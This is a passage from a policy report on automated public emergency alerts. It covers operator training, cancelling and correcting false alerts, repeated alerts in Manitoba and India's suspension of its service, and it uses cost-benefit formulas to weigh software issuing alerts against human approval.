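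The choice of practice cases matters. Seven of the 16 pilots in the simulator study said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instruments, but they handled the faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Staff at a tsunami centre that replays the March 2011 tsunami every year will become very good at handling that event, but not necessarily others. It would be better to vary the place, date and fault. The first magnitude could be too low in one drill, a communications link could corrupt data from several stations in another, and nothing could be wrong in a third.

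Replays can't cover a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge proposed teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses, and she found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Staff at a warning centre might learn to check a second source that doesn't share equipment with the first, or to ask what else should be happening if the warning is right.

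Surprise drills, unlike scheduled replays, test whether a tired or busy person can work out what is going on. The pilots' failure to check a second altimeter came to light partly because nobody had told them the fault warnings were off. But surprise is also risky, as the unannounced drill in Hawaii showed. The drill should run on a closed system, with a supervisor who knows about it and enough staff left to handle a real emergency.

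Trainers should also keep planted errors out of the live software. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert would lead them to distrust the system. An operator who suspects that a strange tsunami reading is another test might lose a critical minute.

### Working without the software

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and the transplant society recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. A forecaster could write all the warnings without the software on one shift in ten. If the software improves warnings, more dangerous storms may go unwarned during this practice. Suppose 200 dangerous storms cross a region each year, and forecasters catch 90% of them with the software and 85% without it. If they handled one storm in ten manually, the service would miss about one more dangerous storm a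 year.

Manual shifts may not prevent overreliance either. After the Polish centres introduced AI, they still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations, or 47%, without it. If the AI caused the decline, doing almost half the examinations without it did not protect the doctors. Few weather services would accept anything close to that share of manual work. Manual work probably does more to preserve skill than to restore attention, so it makes most sense for minor warnings and for recruits who are still learning.

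A less demanding alternative is for operators to write down their own judgement before they see the software's. A forecaster might record the warning level, the area and a probability, then open the draft and decide what to issue. This gives forecasters practice on real weather while the public still benefits from the software. It also makes overreliance harder, because the forecaster has to notice any disagreement. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that researchers study "cognitive forcing techniques", which make people think before they accept an answer, as a remedy. Snellman's weekly rankings, which also made forecasters compare their own work with the computer's, are the nearest thing to evidence from forecasting.

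Recording a judgement takes time, and a two-minute delay matters far more for a tornado than for rain expected days later. Bainbridge also cites a study in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. A service could avoid much of the delay and extra work by asking for a recorded judgement on one warning in ten and dropping the requirement during tornado outbreaks. An operator who sees 100 warnings a year would then have ten judgements to compare with what happened.

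The difficulty of the cases can distort such comparisons, as it can with edited drafts, so *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* recommends measuring skill on comparable cases done without AI. A weather service could give its forecasters the same few replayed storms before it introduces new software, and similar ones a year later. Without the earlier test, it won't know what its staff could do before the change, which was also the problem with the pilot study.

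### Practice alerts, minimum staffing and backup desks

Local officials need to practise sending alerts as well as judging the danger. According to the National Academies, FEMA requires training before it gives an agency access to its alerting gateway. Once an agency has access, sending a practice message in FEMA's closed test lab would take perhaps ten minutes a month and would quickly reveal expired accounts and confusing menus.

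An official who has to send a monthly practice message could easily start resending last month's text. Practice would be more useful if a colleague gave the official a few gauge readings and a simulated phone call from a resident, and the official had to decide whether to send an alert, to whom and with what advice. In some exercises, the right decision should be to send no alert.

Minimum staffing is the most direct protection against losing awareness, because one person can follow the hazard while another answers calls. It is also the most expensive, since a single post staffed day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. An employee works about 1,800 hours after holidays and sick leave, so one post needs almost five people and two posts need almost ten. A county office with one employee cannot meet this requirement, though national centres can.

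Small agencies could share the cost through a regional desk that is always open. The National Academies proposed a state or federal help desk for officials who issue alerts. Its staff could talk a part-time official through the software at three in the morning, or act as the second reader for an alert to a large area. A desk with more authority could also send the alert if the local official didn't answer.

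Staff at the desk would get practice that no single county could provide. If 50 counties each had four automatic warnings a year, the staff would see 200 and need to intervene in one. If five people shared the shifts, each would still face a real problem only once in five years, so they would need simulations too. But training five people every month is far easier than training 50 part-time officials.

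Staff at a regional desk know less about each place, such as which bridge floods first. They could also get calls from a dozen counties at once during a large storm. Counties would have to supply maps and prepared messages beforehand, and practise handing over to the desk at night. They would also have to agree on how long the desk should wait for an answer before sending an alert on its own authority. If the desk can only give advice, a flood warning may still have to wait until a county official wakes up.

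## Stopping, cancelling and correcting an alert

An operator can stop an alert completely before it goes out. Once phones have shown it, even a well-trained operator who recognises within seconds that it is false can only send another message and try to reach the same people.

### What an operator can still undo

Before sending an alert, an operator can change or drop the draft without the public finding out. The only drawback is the delay, which can be serious when the hazard is close.

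After an alert is first sent, carriers may repeat it for people who enter the area later. Cancelling the alert stops the repeats, so its effect depends on when each carrier repeats alerts. Based on the practices carriers described in 2021, Verizon repeated an alert once, after a minute, so a cancellation after three minutes would stop nothing. T-Mobile's newer networks had repeated a test message every five minutes, so the same cancellation would come before the first repeat.

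FEMA's *TIP #31* (2020), a page of advice for agencies that use the federal gateway, warns that the public will not hear about a cancellation unless the agency sends a new alert. Without one, people whose phones have already sounded cannot tell from the original alert that it has been cancelled.

A new alert correcting an earlier one won't reach everyone who received the original. FEMA points out that a phone can receive an alert but miss the follow-up message because its owner has left the area or turned alerts off. Someone who drove 20 miles to obey a false evacuation order may therefore be among the last to learn that it was false.

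Radio and television are even less dependable. US stations don't have to carry local alerts, they usually play each one only once, and they probably won't forward an update or cancellation. FEMA advises agencies to send corrections over every system that carried the false alert, and to have a procedure for telling the media and police.

The agency that issued an alert has to judge whether it is accurate, watch how the public responds, and cancel or update it if necessary. FEMA's staff do not do any of this, and the agency does not need their approval to cancel or update an alert.

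### Update, cancel and error messages

The Common Alerting Protocol, the format that FEMA's gateway requires, gives every message a type. The first message about a danger has the type "Alert". Three other types matter when something changes or goes wrong:

| Type | What it does in the delivery system | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Replaces an earlier message with new text, times or area | The new details, if they reach the phone |
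| Cancel | Ends an earlier message | Nothing, unless a correction follows |
| Error | Tells the sender that a receiving system has rejected a message | Nothing |

An "Error" message is only a reply from one computer to another, but the name might lead an operator who has just sent a false alert to think it is the message to use.

An update or cancellation has to identify the earlier message it refers to. Suppose a county has two alerts in force, a false one for a flood and a real one for smoke from a chemical fire. If the operator tries to cancel the flood alert but picks the wrong one from the list, people near the fire lose their alert and the false flood alert stays in force.

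An update replaces the text of an alert, so in principle it could withdraw and correct the alert in one step. But FEMA tells agencies to keep the original event code when they send an update, so broadcasting equipment might announce the correction as a second tornado warning. A cancellation followed by a separate correction takes longer but is harder to misread. FEMA adds that some alerting software may be unable to update or cancel alerts at all, and it is better for an agency to discover this in a test than during a real alert.

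Each message also has a status, such as "Actual", "Exercise" or "Test", so that equipment can treat a test differently from a real alert. The status protects the public only if the sender sets it correctly and every relay acts on it.

### Controls and the risks they add

Designers can build controls into an alerting system to catch errors or limit their effects, but each control creates a new way for a real warning to fail.

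| Control | Problem it can limit | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Veto window | An alert that an operator can see is wrong | Delays real alerts |
| Plausibility check | A broken or misread instrument | Blocks a real event because it is extraordinary |
| Approval above a set area or population | A local alert that goes to a whole city | Holds up the alert for a large disaster |
| Limit on repeats | The same warning sounding again and again | Hides an update that people need |
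| Automatic expiry | An alert that nobody remembered to end | Ends an alert while the danger continues |
| Prepared correction | A long silence after a false alert | Sends confusing or untrue text very quickly |
| Switch that suspends automatic sending | A fault that would cause more false alerts | Leaves real events without an alert |
| Manual fallback | No alerts at all while the software is off | Depends on slow steps that staff seldom practise |

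A veto window delays correct alerts as well as false ones. Suppose software sends 200 alerts a year and one of them is false. A five-minute window delays the other 199 by five minutes each, a total of more than 16 hours of lost lead time for a chance to stop one mistake. Letting the operator release alerts early reduces this delay. Most of the remaining delay then affects alerts that nobody is available to read, which a veto window can't stop anyway.

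A plausibility check compares a reading with other evidence before the software acts on it. A simple check might reject any reading that shows a river rising faster than it ever has before. That would catch many broken gauges, but it could also reject a record flood. Japan's forecasters had a similar problem in 2011, when an earthquake magnitude that matched their expectations turned out to be far too low.

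A better check is whether a second gauge or the rainfall radar agrees, because that depends on what is happening now, not on what people have seen before. The check is unreliable if the two sources share a fault, as several of ShakeAlert's stations did in December 2025.

A limit on the area an alert can cover has to apply to the finished message. In Denver in January 2026, officials selected two blocks and the software alerted the whole city, so a limit applied only to the officials' request would not have stopped the alert. To avoid delaying warnings of large disasters, the software could alert the most threatened places immediately, up to the limit, and request approval only for the rest. In Valencia, officials could then have warned the towns along the Poyo ravine while they argued about the rest of the province.

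Automatic expiry works well for short-lived hazards. But if every alert expired after an hour, a tsunami alert like the one that lasted 39 hours on the US west coast would need 38 renewals. One missed renewal would end the alert early, and people might take the silence as an all-clear. Each renewal could also make phones sound again. The expiry time should suit the hazard, and the software should prompt the operator well before the alert expires.

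### Repeated tornado alerts in Manitoba

The case for limiting repeat alerts comes from a storm in southern Manitoba on 9 June 2026. Abas (2026), in *Two tornadoes confirmed in Manitoba during Tuesday's storm*, reports at least two tornadoes, near Ste. Anne and Dufrost. The danger was real, but Instant Weather's *Massive Upgrade to Environment Canada's Warning System Coming as Early as Tuesday* places the tornadoes 30 to 50 kilometres south of Winnipeg.

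Some Manitoba residents received 16 to 20 notifications, according to iPhone in Canada's *CRTC Demands Answers From Bell, Rogers, Telus Over Emergency Alert Spam* (2026). Winnipeg's mayor, Scott Gillingham, counted at least 20 in one evening, Sanders reported in *Alerts aplenty* (2026). Canada's system does not let people opt out of alerts, according to CityNews' *Canada's Alert Ready system to be tested across the country Wednesday* (2026). The system issued 1,215 alerts across the country in the first ten months of 2026.

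An alert passes through three organisations on its way to a Canadian phone. Environment and Climate Change Canada, the federal department that issues weather warnings, sends it to Pelmorex, the company that runs the national Alert Ready system. Pelmorex forwards it to the carriers. A fault at any stage could duplicate the alert, and a filter at any stage could remove the duplicates.

The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), which regulates the carriers, wrote to Pelmorex, Bell, Rogers and Telus in August (CRTC, *Telecom*, 2026). It asked each company about its role, how its systems performed, what contributed to the over-alerting, and what the company has done or could do about it. The CRTC listed timing, targeting, translation and update messages as possible factors.

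Rogers and Telus replied that they were not to blame (Abas, 2026, *Rogers, Telus deny blame for June twister alert barrage*). Telus said it received 133 alert requests for Manitoba in about 13 hours. Its system automatically suppressed most of them because they contained identical information, but it sent 17 alerts in Winnipeg.

If that account is right, the filter worked as designed, but the design was too narrow. A filter that removes only identical messages may let through a warning with a new end time or an added district, so a person who is sent 17 slightly different warnings can still get 17 alarms.

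Some phones may also have repeated alerts, since a reminder setting can repeat an alert until the owner acknowledges it, according to the Government of Manitoba. But 17 separate alerts would account for most of what people reported. Telus's figures don't show whether the weather service issued too many warnings or Pelmorex's system multiplied them. Pelmorex announced its own investigation after the storm.

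Canada has since changed how forecasters choose the area for these warnings. They used to select fixed zones, some several hundred kilometres across, according to CityNews' *New targeted alert system for tornado, severe thunderstorm warnings deploying across Canada* (2026). They now draw a polygon around the places where they expect the worst effects. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Government of Canada launches improvements to tornado and thunderstorm warnings* (2026) confirmed the launch on 12 August and predicted fewer phone alerts. The department had planned the change for June but postponed it, according to a notice to data users from its weather service.

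Polygons should help people who are far from a storm, but people in its path could get more alerts than before. Polygons move with the storm and can overlap. If a phone sounds every time a forecaster redraws one, someone near the middle of the path could hear a dozen alarms for a single tornado. Apps also won't all switch to polygons at once. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *New targeted warnings for severe thunderstorms and tornadoes* (2026) explains that the department will keep supplying the old zone data to apps that have not switched. One app on a phone might therefore show a warning for the owner's location while another shows none.

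Capping the number of alerts would be dangerous. Dave Sills, who directs the Northern Tornadoes Project at Western University, told CityNews that residents worry more about alerts that arrive late or never. With a cap of five alerts an evening, residents could miss a sixth about a tornado heading towards their street. Under a safer rule, phones would sound when their owners first come under a warning, and again when the danger or the advice changes. Other updates could arrive silently.

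### Turning a system off

When a fault keeps causing false alerts, the quickest remedy is to stop the software from sending anything. India did this nationwide. It launched a cell broadcast system in May 2026, according to DNA India's *India's emergency alert system faces temporary suspension after NDMA advisory* (2026). On 12 June, the National Disaster Management Authority issued an advisory to suspend the service as a precaution until further notice, according to LatestLY's *Cell Broadcast-Public Warning Service Suspended Temporarily After NDMA Advisory* (2026).

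India suspended its Cell Broadcast warning alerts, and officials gave no reason. *Cell Broadcast warning alerts temporarily suspended in India* (Divya, 2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that an unexpected late-night alert had reached many people, including senior government officials. It is unclear whether the service has since resumed.

India's emergency agencies went back to text messages, television, radio and social media. This was a weak fallback because text messages can arrive late when networks are busy, which the government had given as a reason for building the new system. The suspension also began in June, when the monsoon brings floods to much of the country.

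If India suspended the whole service because of a single late-night alert, the response looks excessive. After the false earthquake alert in December 2025, ShakeAlert's operators disconnected some stations in Nevada and left the rest of the system running. India might instead have restricted the service to alerts approved by a senior official. But a full stop would make more sense if the fault was in the delivery system, where it could affect any alert. The emergency authority of the United Arab Emirates, for example, blamed incorrect alerts on a technical issue in its early warning system, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE confirms technical issue behind incorrect alert messages*.

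A suspension switch is safer if staff can choose to turn off one sensor, one source of automatic alerts or the whole system. The agency also has to decide who may use the switch at night. Each suspension should expire unless somebody renews it. Otherwise, automatic alerts that staff suspended after a false one in March may still be off when the river floods in July.

While the software is off, people have to do its work. An operator who checks 40 river gauges by hand, spending 30 seconds on each, needs 20 minutes for one round, and a river can rise several feet in that time. A realistic manual plan would list the five or six most important gauges, the level at which to warn each town, and who comes in to help.

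### What people want to know after a false alert

Some false alerts begin as tests, which are easier to prepare for because the agency already knows what the test message says. Ontario's emergency operations centre tested its alerting system twice a day, and on 12 January 2020 it sent one of the tests, about a nuclear emergency, to the public. Human error was the immediate cause, according to CK News Today (2020), but the investigation also found systemic problems that contributed to the false alert and delayed its cancellation. With about 730 tests a year, someone was likely to use the wrong system eventually, so a correction should have been ready.

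A prepared correction can still fail if it leaves out what people need to know. After ShakeAlert's misplaced test message alarmed Ridgecrest in May 2020, a follow-up came quickly. It included the words "cancelled" and "requires investigation" to describe the alert, along with congratulations for people who had protected themselves. According to Nolan, many residents still sheltered for a long time and remained confused after reading it.

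For *Public perceptions of U.S. earthquake early warning post-alert messages*, Sutton, Wood and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 people in Ridgecrest, then discussed possible messages with focus groups elsewhere in Southern California. Participants did not understand what the agency was investigating, and most disliked the congratulations in the messages. They mainly wanted to be told explicitly whether they were safe.

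The earthquakes of July 2019 help explain the confusion. Someone who has just been told to take cover might reasonably read "requires investigation" to mean that an earthquake may still be coming. The word "cancelled" refers only to the message, not to any earthquake.

One participant pointed out that seismologists cannot promise that no earthquake will follow, but others preferred definite wording, such as "no further action is required". An agency can satisfy both views by stating only what it knows: no earthquake has happened, the alert was a mistake, and people can stop taking cover. Sutton recommends addressing safety first, then the organisation's reputation and public education. The Ridgecrest message left out the statement about safety.

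In *The Post-Alert Lexicon*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2025) turned this research into templates for 45 hazards and for missing persons. They analysed every follow-up message sent through WEA from 2012 to 2022 and tested alternatives for wildfires, earthquakes and bomb threats. Messages that described how the danger had ended and what people could now do were easier to understand than the usual "all clear", and readers trusted the sender more.

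These templates mostly suit a real danger that has ended, so they need some changes for a false alert. "The fire is out" would be untrue if there had never been a fire, and could damage trust once people found out. The experiments also covered only three hazards, so an agency that adapts a template for floods or dam failures should test it with local residents first.

Staff have to know what kind of mistake they are correcting before they choose a template. *Developing post-alert messaging for ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system* (McBride, Bostrom and colleagues, 2020), which USGS published three months after the Ridgecrest alert, provides a decision tree for this, with message templates for different situations and channels. Insurance Journal (2023) also reported that USGS had written such messages in advance.

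A decision tree replaces a discussion about wording with a few factual questions. For an earthquake alert, staff might ask whether an earthquake happened, and then whether the people who received the alert were likely to feel it. In December 2025, an alert went out for an earthquake that hadn't happened, so people needed a correction. In June 2026, a real earthquake near Willits set off phones in the Bay Area, where most people felt nothing. They needed to know that the earthquake was real but too far away to harm them, not that the alert was a mistake.

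Communication after an alert is still a "critical need", according to Sutton and Bertola in *Seconds Matter*, a podcast episode about a false ShakeAlert activation in California and Nevada.

### A false flood alert, minute by minute

This invented example shows how the controls could work together. A county sends automatic flood alerts for one valley and shares a regional desk with its neighbours. It has one operator on duty when a floating tree hits a river gauge in the middle of the night.

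| Time | Who acts | What happens | What is already written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Software | The gauge jumps from 1.4 to 4.6 metres. Radar shows heavy rain, so the reading passes the plausibility check. The software starts a three-minute veto window and phones the operator | The flood threshold, map and alert text |
| 2:03 | Software | The operator is on another call and doesn't answer. The software alerts 6,000 phones, below the county's limit of 10,000 | The expiry time, two hours later |
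| 2:04 | Operator | She hears the alert on her own phone and opens the gauge display | A list of other evidence to check |
| 2:06 | Operator | The gauges upstream and downstream are steady, and a camera at the bridge shows the river at its normal level | A rule that two independent sources must contradict the alert |
| 2:07 | Operator | She cancels the alert and suspends automatic alerts from the damaged gauge only | The cancellation command |
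| 2:08 | Operator | She checks the time and place in the correction and sends it to phones, radio and television | The correction, in long and short versions |
| 2:10 | Regional desk | Staff check that the gateway accepted the correction, then call the sheriff and the local radio station | A call list and a script |
| 2:15 | Regional desk | Staff post the correction online and ask deputies to stop drivers who are leaving the valley | The same text |
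| Next morning | Technician | He repairs the gauge and compares it with a hand measurement before anyone reconnects it | A checklist for returning a gauge to service |

The correction goes out five minutes after the alert, compared with 38 minutes in Hawaii. The operator works quickly because she only has to decide whether the river is flooding and check that the correction has the right time and place. She doesn't have to write anything or ask for permission.

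The long version might read: "The 2:03 AM flood alert for the lower valley was a mistake. The river is not flooding. You do not need to leave. If you have left, you can go home." The short version, for older networks, might read: "2:03 AM flood alert was an ERROR. River is not flooding. You can stay or return home." Details about the tree and the gauge can go on the county's website later.

The call to the sheriff matters because other people may be acting on the false alert. A deputy who has not heard about the correction could keep knocking on doors and telling people to leave. In December 2024, Berkeley sounded its evacuation sirens just after the tsunami warning had ended.

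The operator was busy and did not stop the alert during the veto window, and the plausibility check let it through because it was raining. A check that also required the upstream gauge to rise would have stopped the alert, but it would also have blocked a warning for a flood that began on a side stream between the two gauges. The county may reasonably accept an occasional false alert if it can correct it within minutes.

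The operator's job is much harder if the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the bridge camera is dark and the downstream gauge has stopped reporting. The steady upstream gauge then suggests that the alert is false but does not prove it. She should leave the alert in force and send an update saying that a gauge may be faulty, that staff are checking and that people should stay away from the river until they hear more at 2:20.

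If a missed flood does 19 times as much harm as a false alert, as in the earlier calculation, she should keep the alert active as long as she thinks the chance of a flood is above 5%. She should probably be even more cautious about sending a correction, because a mistaken one could bring families back to the river after they had reached safety.

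## How to divide decisions between software and operators

In the flood example, the county let software send the alert and relied on an operator to correct it five minutes later. The county could instead have required her approval before the alert went out. That would have prevented the false alarm caused by the floating tree, but it would also have delayed a real flood alert until she finished her phone call. People argue for both arrangements, often with different hazards in mind.

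### The case for approval before issue

An operator may know things that no instrument measures, such as that a festival has filled the meadow by the river. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, stresses such local knowledge. Its policy page *Artificial intelligence* makes human experts responsible for evaluating AI outputs, considering local vulnerabilities and turning technical information into action. The page also warns that AI models may perform less well during rare events and in regions with few observations. Most disasters are rare events, so requiring an operator's approval puts a person in charge when the software has the least training data to draw on.

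When an operator approves a warning, the public also has someone to question about it. In her July 2026 speech *AI in Disaster Resilience*, WMO Secretary-General Celeste Saulo argued that people trust official warnings because they come from public institutions that understand local risks and remain accountable to their communities. She said AI should "enhance that public service mission, not bypass it".

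In *Keeping humans in the loop*, an essay on emergency management, Kates and Martuscello write that complex systems fail in unexpected ways. Many of the most capable AI tools also depend on a network connection, which a storm can cut, so staff must still be able to work without them. The essay compares emergency managers to airline captains, whom passengers still expect to see on board however good the autopilot is. The comparison fits supervision better than approval, because a captain watches the autopilot and takes over when necessary but doesn't approve each turn.

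Supporters of approval answer the argument about speed by pointing out that WMO wants speed to come with reliability, accountability and public trust. A quick alert that sends families down a flooded road may do more harm than a slower one that sends them to higher ground.

However, these organisations do not ask for a person to approve every alert. *Leveraging AI to enhance multi-hazard early warning systems*, a report from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), calls for human oversight of life-safety decisions and clear accountability. An agency could meet that request by supervising alerts after software sends them. WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025) describes AI as a complement to traditional forecasting tools, not a replacement. The Congress, a meeting of WMO's member countries, also emphasised the authority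 of national weather services. This helps settle which institution should issue warnings, but not whether someone there must read each one first.

### The case for automatic issue

ShakeAlert's designers let software send earthquake alerts because human review would use up the warning time. Some people in flood valleys want automatic alerts because the officials responsible may be asleep, as they were in the 2025 flood in Texas. A code enforcement officer in Ingram, Texas, dismissed any siren that needs somebody to push a button. Germany's weather service sees consistency as a reason to automate, since its forecasters' warnings vary while software applies the same rule throughout a night shift.

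Supporters of automatic issue can reply to the argument about context that people can supply most of it before or after the alert. Before the flood season, they can mark the campsites on the map and write suitable advice for each. After the alert goes out, an operator can send an update about a closed bridge. Most residents would be better off with a basic alert now and the details in five minutes than with a complete alert in ten.

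Human approval doesn't guarantee accountability either. In Valencia, so many people took part in the decision that they still dispute who caused the delay. Approval is also unlikely to make a community trust the next warning more if people died while officials discussed the wording of the last one.

Because software applies the same rule everywhere, a fault in a national release affects every office's warnings until somebody finds it, whereas a forecaster who misjudges hail affects only one office's. Whether to issue warnings automatically or require approval depends on how reliable the trigger is and on how quickly and how well people review what it produces.

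### When a review is worth the delay

A simple calculation can combine these considerations to compare sending every alert automatically with having an operator review each one first. It is an illustration with invented inputs, not an established method.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The chance that a trigger is real |
| *L* | The harm that a timely alert prevents when the danger is real |
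| *F* | The cost of a false alert |
| *r* | The share of false triggers that a reviewer stops |
| *m* | The share of real triggers that a reviewer wrongly blocks |
| *d* | The share of an alert's benefit that people lose because of the delay |

A fraction 1 − *p* of triggers are false, and the reviewer stops a share *r* of them, so review saves (1 − *p*)*rF* per trigger on average. It also does harm when the trigger is real. The reviewer blocks a share *m* of the real alerts, which lose all their benefit, and the others lose a share *d*. The total loss is *pL*[*m* + *d*(1 − *m*)], which is the same as *pL*[*d* + *m*(1 − *d*)]. Review therefore pays when:

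(1 − *p*)*rF* > *pL*[*d* + *m*(1 − *d*)]

The table applies this to three hazards. The last column shows how large *F* must be, compared with *L*, before a review is worthwhile.

| Case | *p* | *r* | *m* | *d* | Review pays if *F* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, near the epicentre | 0.99 | 0.9 | Any | 1 | 110 × *L* |
| Thunderstorm | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 × *L* |
| Tsunami from a distant earthquake | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.016 × *L* |

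For the earthquake, a review takes all the useful time, so *d* is 1 and the number of real alerts the reviewer blocks makes no difference. Review would be worthwhile only if a false alert did more than 110 times as much harm as a real one prevents, or ten times as much if one trigger in ten were false. Most earthquake alerts so far have been for light shaking, so in some places *L* might be so small that *F* exceeds the required multiple of it. But a review that removes the whole benefit of an alert is no better than sending nothing, so the remedy there would be a higher threshold for sending alerts.

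The tsunami is the opposite case. If the waves are five hours away, a check of a few minutes reduces the warning's benefit by about 1%, and evacuating a coast unnecessarily is expensive. Review is worthwhile even if a false alert does only a sixtieth of the harm that a real one prevents.

The thunderstorm result gives weather services less reason to require approval. If a missed event does 19 times as much harm as a false alert, the ratio used earlier for floods, *F* is about 0.05 × *L*, far below the 0.32 × *L* needed to justify review. On these inputs, the service should send the drafts automatically. Review could still be justified if reviewers were faster and more reliable. If they blocked one real storm in 100 and the delay reduced the benefit by 2%, the *F* needed would fall to just under 0.05 × *L*.

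The review could also be justified if forecasters improve the alerts they let through, a benefit the formula omits. In the thunderstorm case, the review preserves 81% of the original benefit because it blocks some warnings and delays others. If forecasters' edits made the remaining warnings about 23% more effective, the review would be justified even if false alerts did no harm. The trials in Oklahoma did not establish whether edits help that much.

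### When nobody answers

The same reasoning can help an agency choose between approval and a veto window, which differ mainly when the operator doesn't answer.

Under approval, the alert doesn't go out, and the expected loss is *pL*. With a veto window, the alert goes out late, and the expected loss is *pdL* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Approval is therefore better only if (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *p*(1 − *d*)*L*.

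With the thunderstorm inputs, *F* would have to be more than 0.9 × *L*, meaning a false alert would have to do almost as much harm as a real alert prevents. That seems unlikely for a message telling people to go indoors, but more plausible for a missile alert to an entire state or an order to evacuate a hospital.

An unreliable trigger also strengthens the case for operator approval. If only one trigger in 20 is real, approval becomes slightly better even when a missed event is 19 times worse than a false alert. An agency in that position should probably improve its sensors before it debates who should issue alerts.

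### What the calculation leaves out

Alert fatigue makes *F* hard to estimate, as it did for the flood threshold. The tenth false alert of a summer may do much more harm than the first, and an agency that raised *F* to allow for this would have to guess how much to add.

Staffing is another omission. If a county hired almost five people to fill one post day and night, and their only job was to review four automatic warnings a year, each review would cost more than one person's pay for a year. The county might save more lives by spending the money on gauges.

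The formula also treats *r* as fixed, but a reviewer who sees one false trigger in 100 will probably catch a smaller share than one who sees 50 in 100, because the habit of agreeing is stronger. The share will also be low if the reviewer looks at the same faulty data as the software. The 0.9 used in the earthquake case was therefore generous, and review still failed by a wide margin.

Having an operator review a warning before it goes out may help some people and harm others. The delay may spare a city an unnecessary alarm but leave a few families by the river without time to escape. Adding up the total harm doesn't show who bears it, which is a good reason to alert the places nearest the hazard first and have operators review the warnings for everywhere else.

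### Green's objection to human oversight

Agencies often adopt human review without measuring *r* or *m*, although both matter a great deal. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this is a general failing. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, of which 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms, but Green finds that most of the evidence contradicts this.

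People often reject a computer's advice when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Police in London, for example, thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they really were. Explaining the computer's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces overreliance without removing it. Green also argues that agencies contradict themselves when they adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

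Green's second objection is that oversight rules can make a bad system look acceptable. An agency can buy unreliable software, promise that a person will check it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. He cites a man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the software companies blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

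The same thing could happen in a warning office. A county might buy flood software that produces 30 draft alerts on a wet night, most of them wrong. If the only officer on duty approves a false alert at four in the morning, she could lose her job while the official who chose the software keeps his.

Much of Green's evidence, however, comes from courts, policing and welfare, where a reviewer often has no quick way to find out the right answer, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. A flood operator can check the next gauge or a camera on the bridge. The tsunami analysts who correctly held back a Caribbean warning in February 2025 had time to use such evidence.

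Green also cites evidence that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors, and that people can do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the software's answer. These findings suggest that the quality of oversight varies, and that an agency can measure and improve it.

Another difficulty is that Green's framework assumes a person is available. When software is untrustworthy, his default is to leave the decision to people. But in a county with one employee, rejecting imperfect software may mean that nobody makes the decision at three in the morning.

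None of this meets his main demand, that agencies prove their oversight works before relying on it. He proposes experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is running. A warning centre could estimate *r* and *m* from the replayed storms and planted errors it uses for training.

When nearly every alert is correct, even a careful operator will rarely disagree with the software. The centre therefore shouldn't rely only on counting disagreements, although Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

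### Dividing the decisions

Green sorts decisions by how much human discretion they need and how trustworthy the software is. He would leave a decision mainly or entirely to software if it needs little discretion and the software has passed rigorous tests. He adds that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Detecting an earthquake is a prediction problem that needs little discretion. Deciding whether to tell a nursing home to evacuate involves weighing the flood against the danger of moving frail people, so somebody needs to judge the particular case.

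A single warning involves both kinds of decision, so calling the whole system automatic or manual makes little sense. The division below is a starting point based on these questions and the harm a delay could cause.

| Decision | Who should normally make it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | Software, if the hazard is seconds away. Software with a veto window, if it is minutes away or the operator may be asleep. An operator, if it is hours away | Delay costs less as lead time grows |
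| Area | Software up to a limit that officials chose beforehand, and an operator beyond it | In Denver, an alert for two blocks went to a whole city |
| Severity | Software in the first minutes, then a forecaster or duty scientist | Japan's first estimate in 2011 was far too low, and staff could not tell |
| Evacuation advice | An operator, using prepared text. Software should send only advice that is safe almost everywhere | The right advice depends on roads, buildings and who is there |
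| Update | Software for times and positions, and an operator for changes in advice | In Manitoba, a flood of minor updates may have set off repeated alarms |
| Ending | An operator, except for short-lived hazards whose alerts can expire | In the Caribbean, broken gauges made it harder to tell that a tsunami was over |
| Thresholds | People, in advance and on the record | A threshold trades false alerts against missed events |
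| Suspension of the system | The operator on duty for one source, and a senior official for the whole system | India's full suspension left the public with slower channels |

An office with forecasters on duty all night has little reason to replace approval of the first alert with a veto window on ordinary days. The window would matter in a large outbreak, when drafts might otherwise wait while a forecaster works on another storm.

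Severity is the hardest decision to divide between software and operators. In 2011, Japan's staff would have gained very little from studying the same magnitude estimate for longer, so Japan now uses automatic checks for an underestimate. Software can apply a cautious rule like this in the first minutes, but someone has to decide beforehand how cautious it should be.

Ending an alert calls for more human control than starting one, because delay usually does less harm and a mistake does more. The same formula works if *p* becomes the chance that the danger is over, *L* the benefit of letting people go home promptly, and *F* the harm from a mistaken all-clear. Suppose that the software is right 95% of the time, that a reviewer catches half its mistakes but wrongly extends one in ten alerts that should end, and that the delay removes 5% of the benefit. Review is then worthwhile if *F* is more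 than about 5.5 times *L*. During a tsunami, a mistaken all-clear could easily do hundreds of times as much harm as keeping people on high ground for another half-hour.

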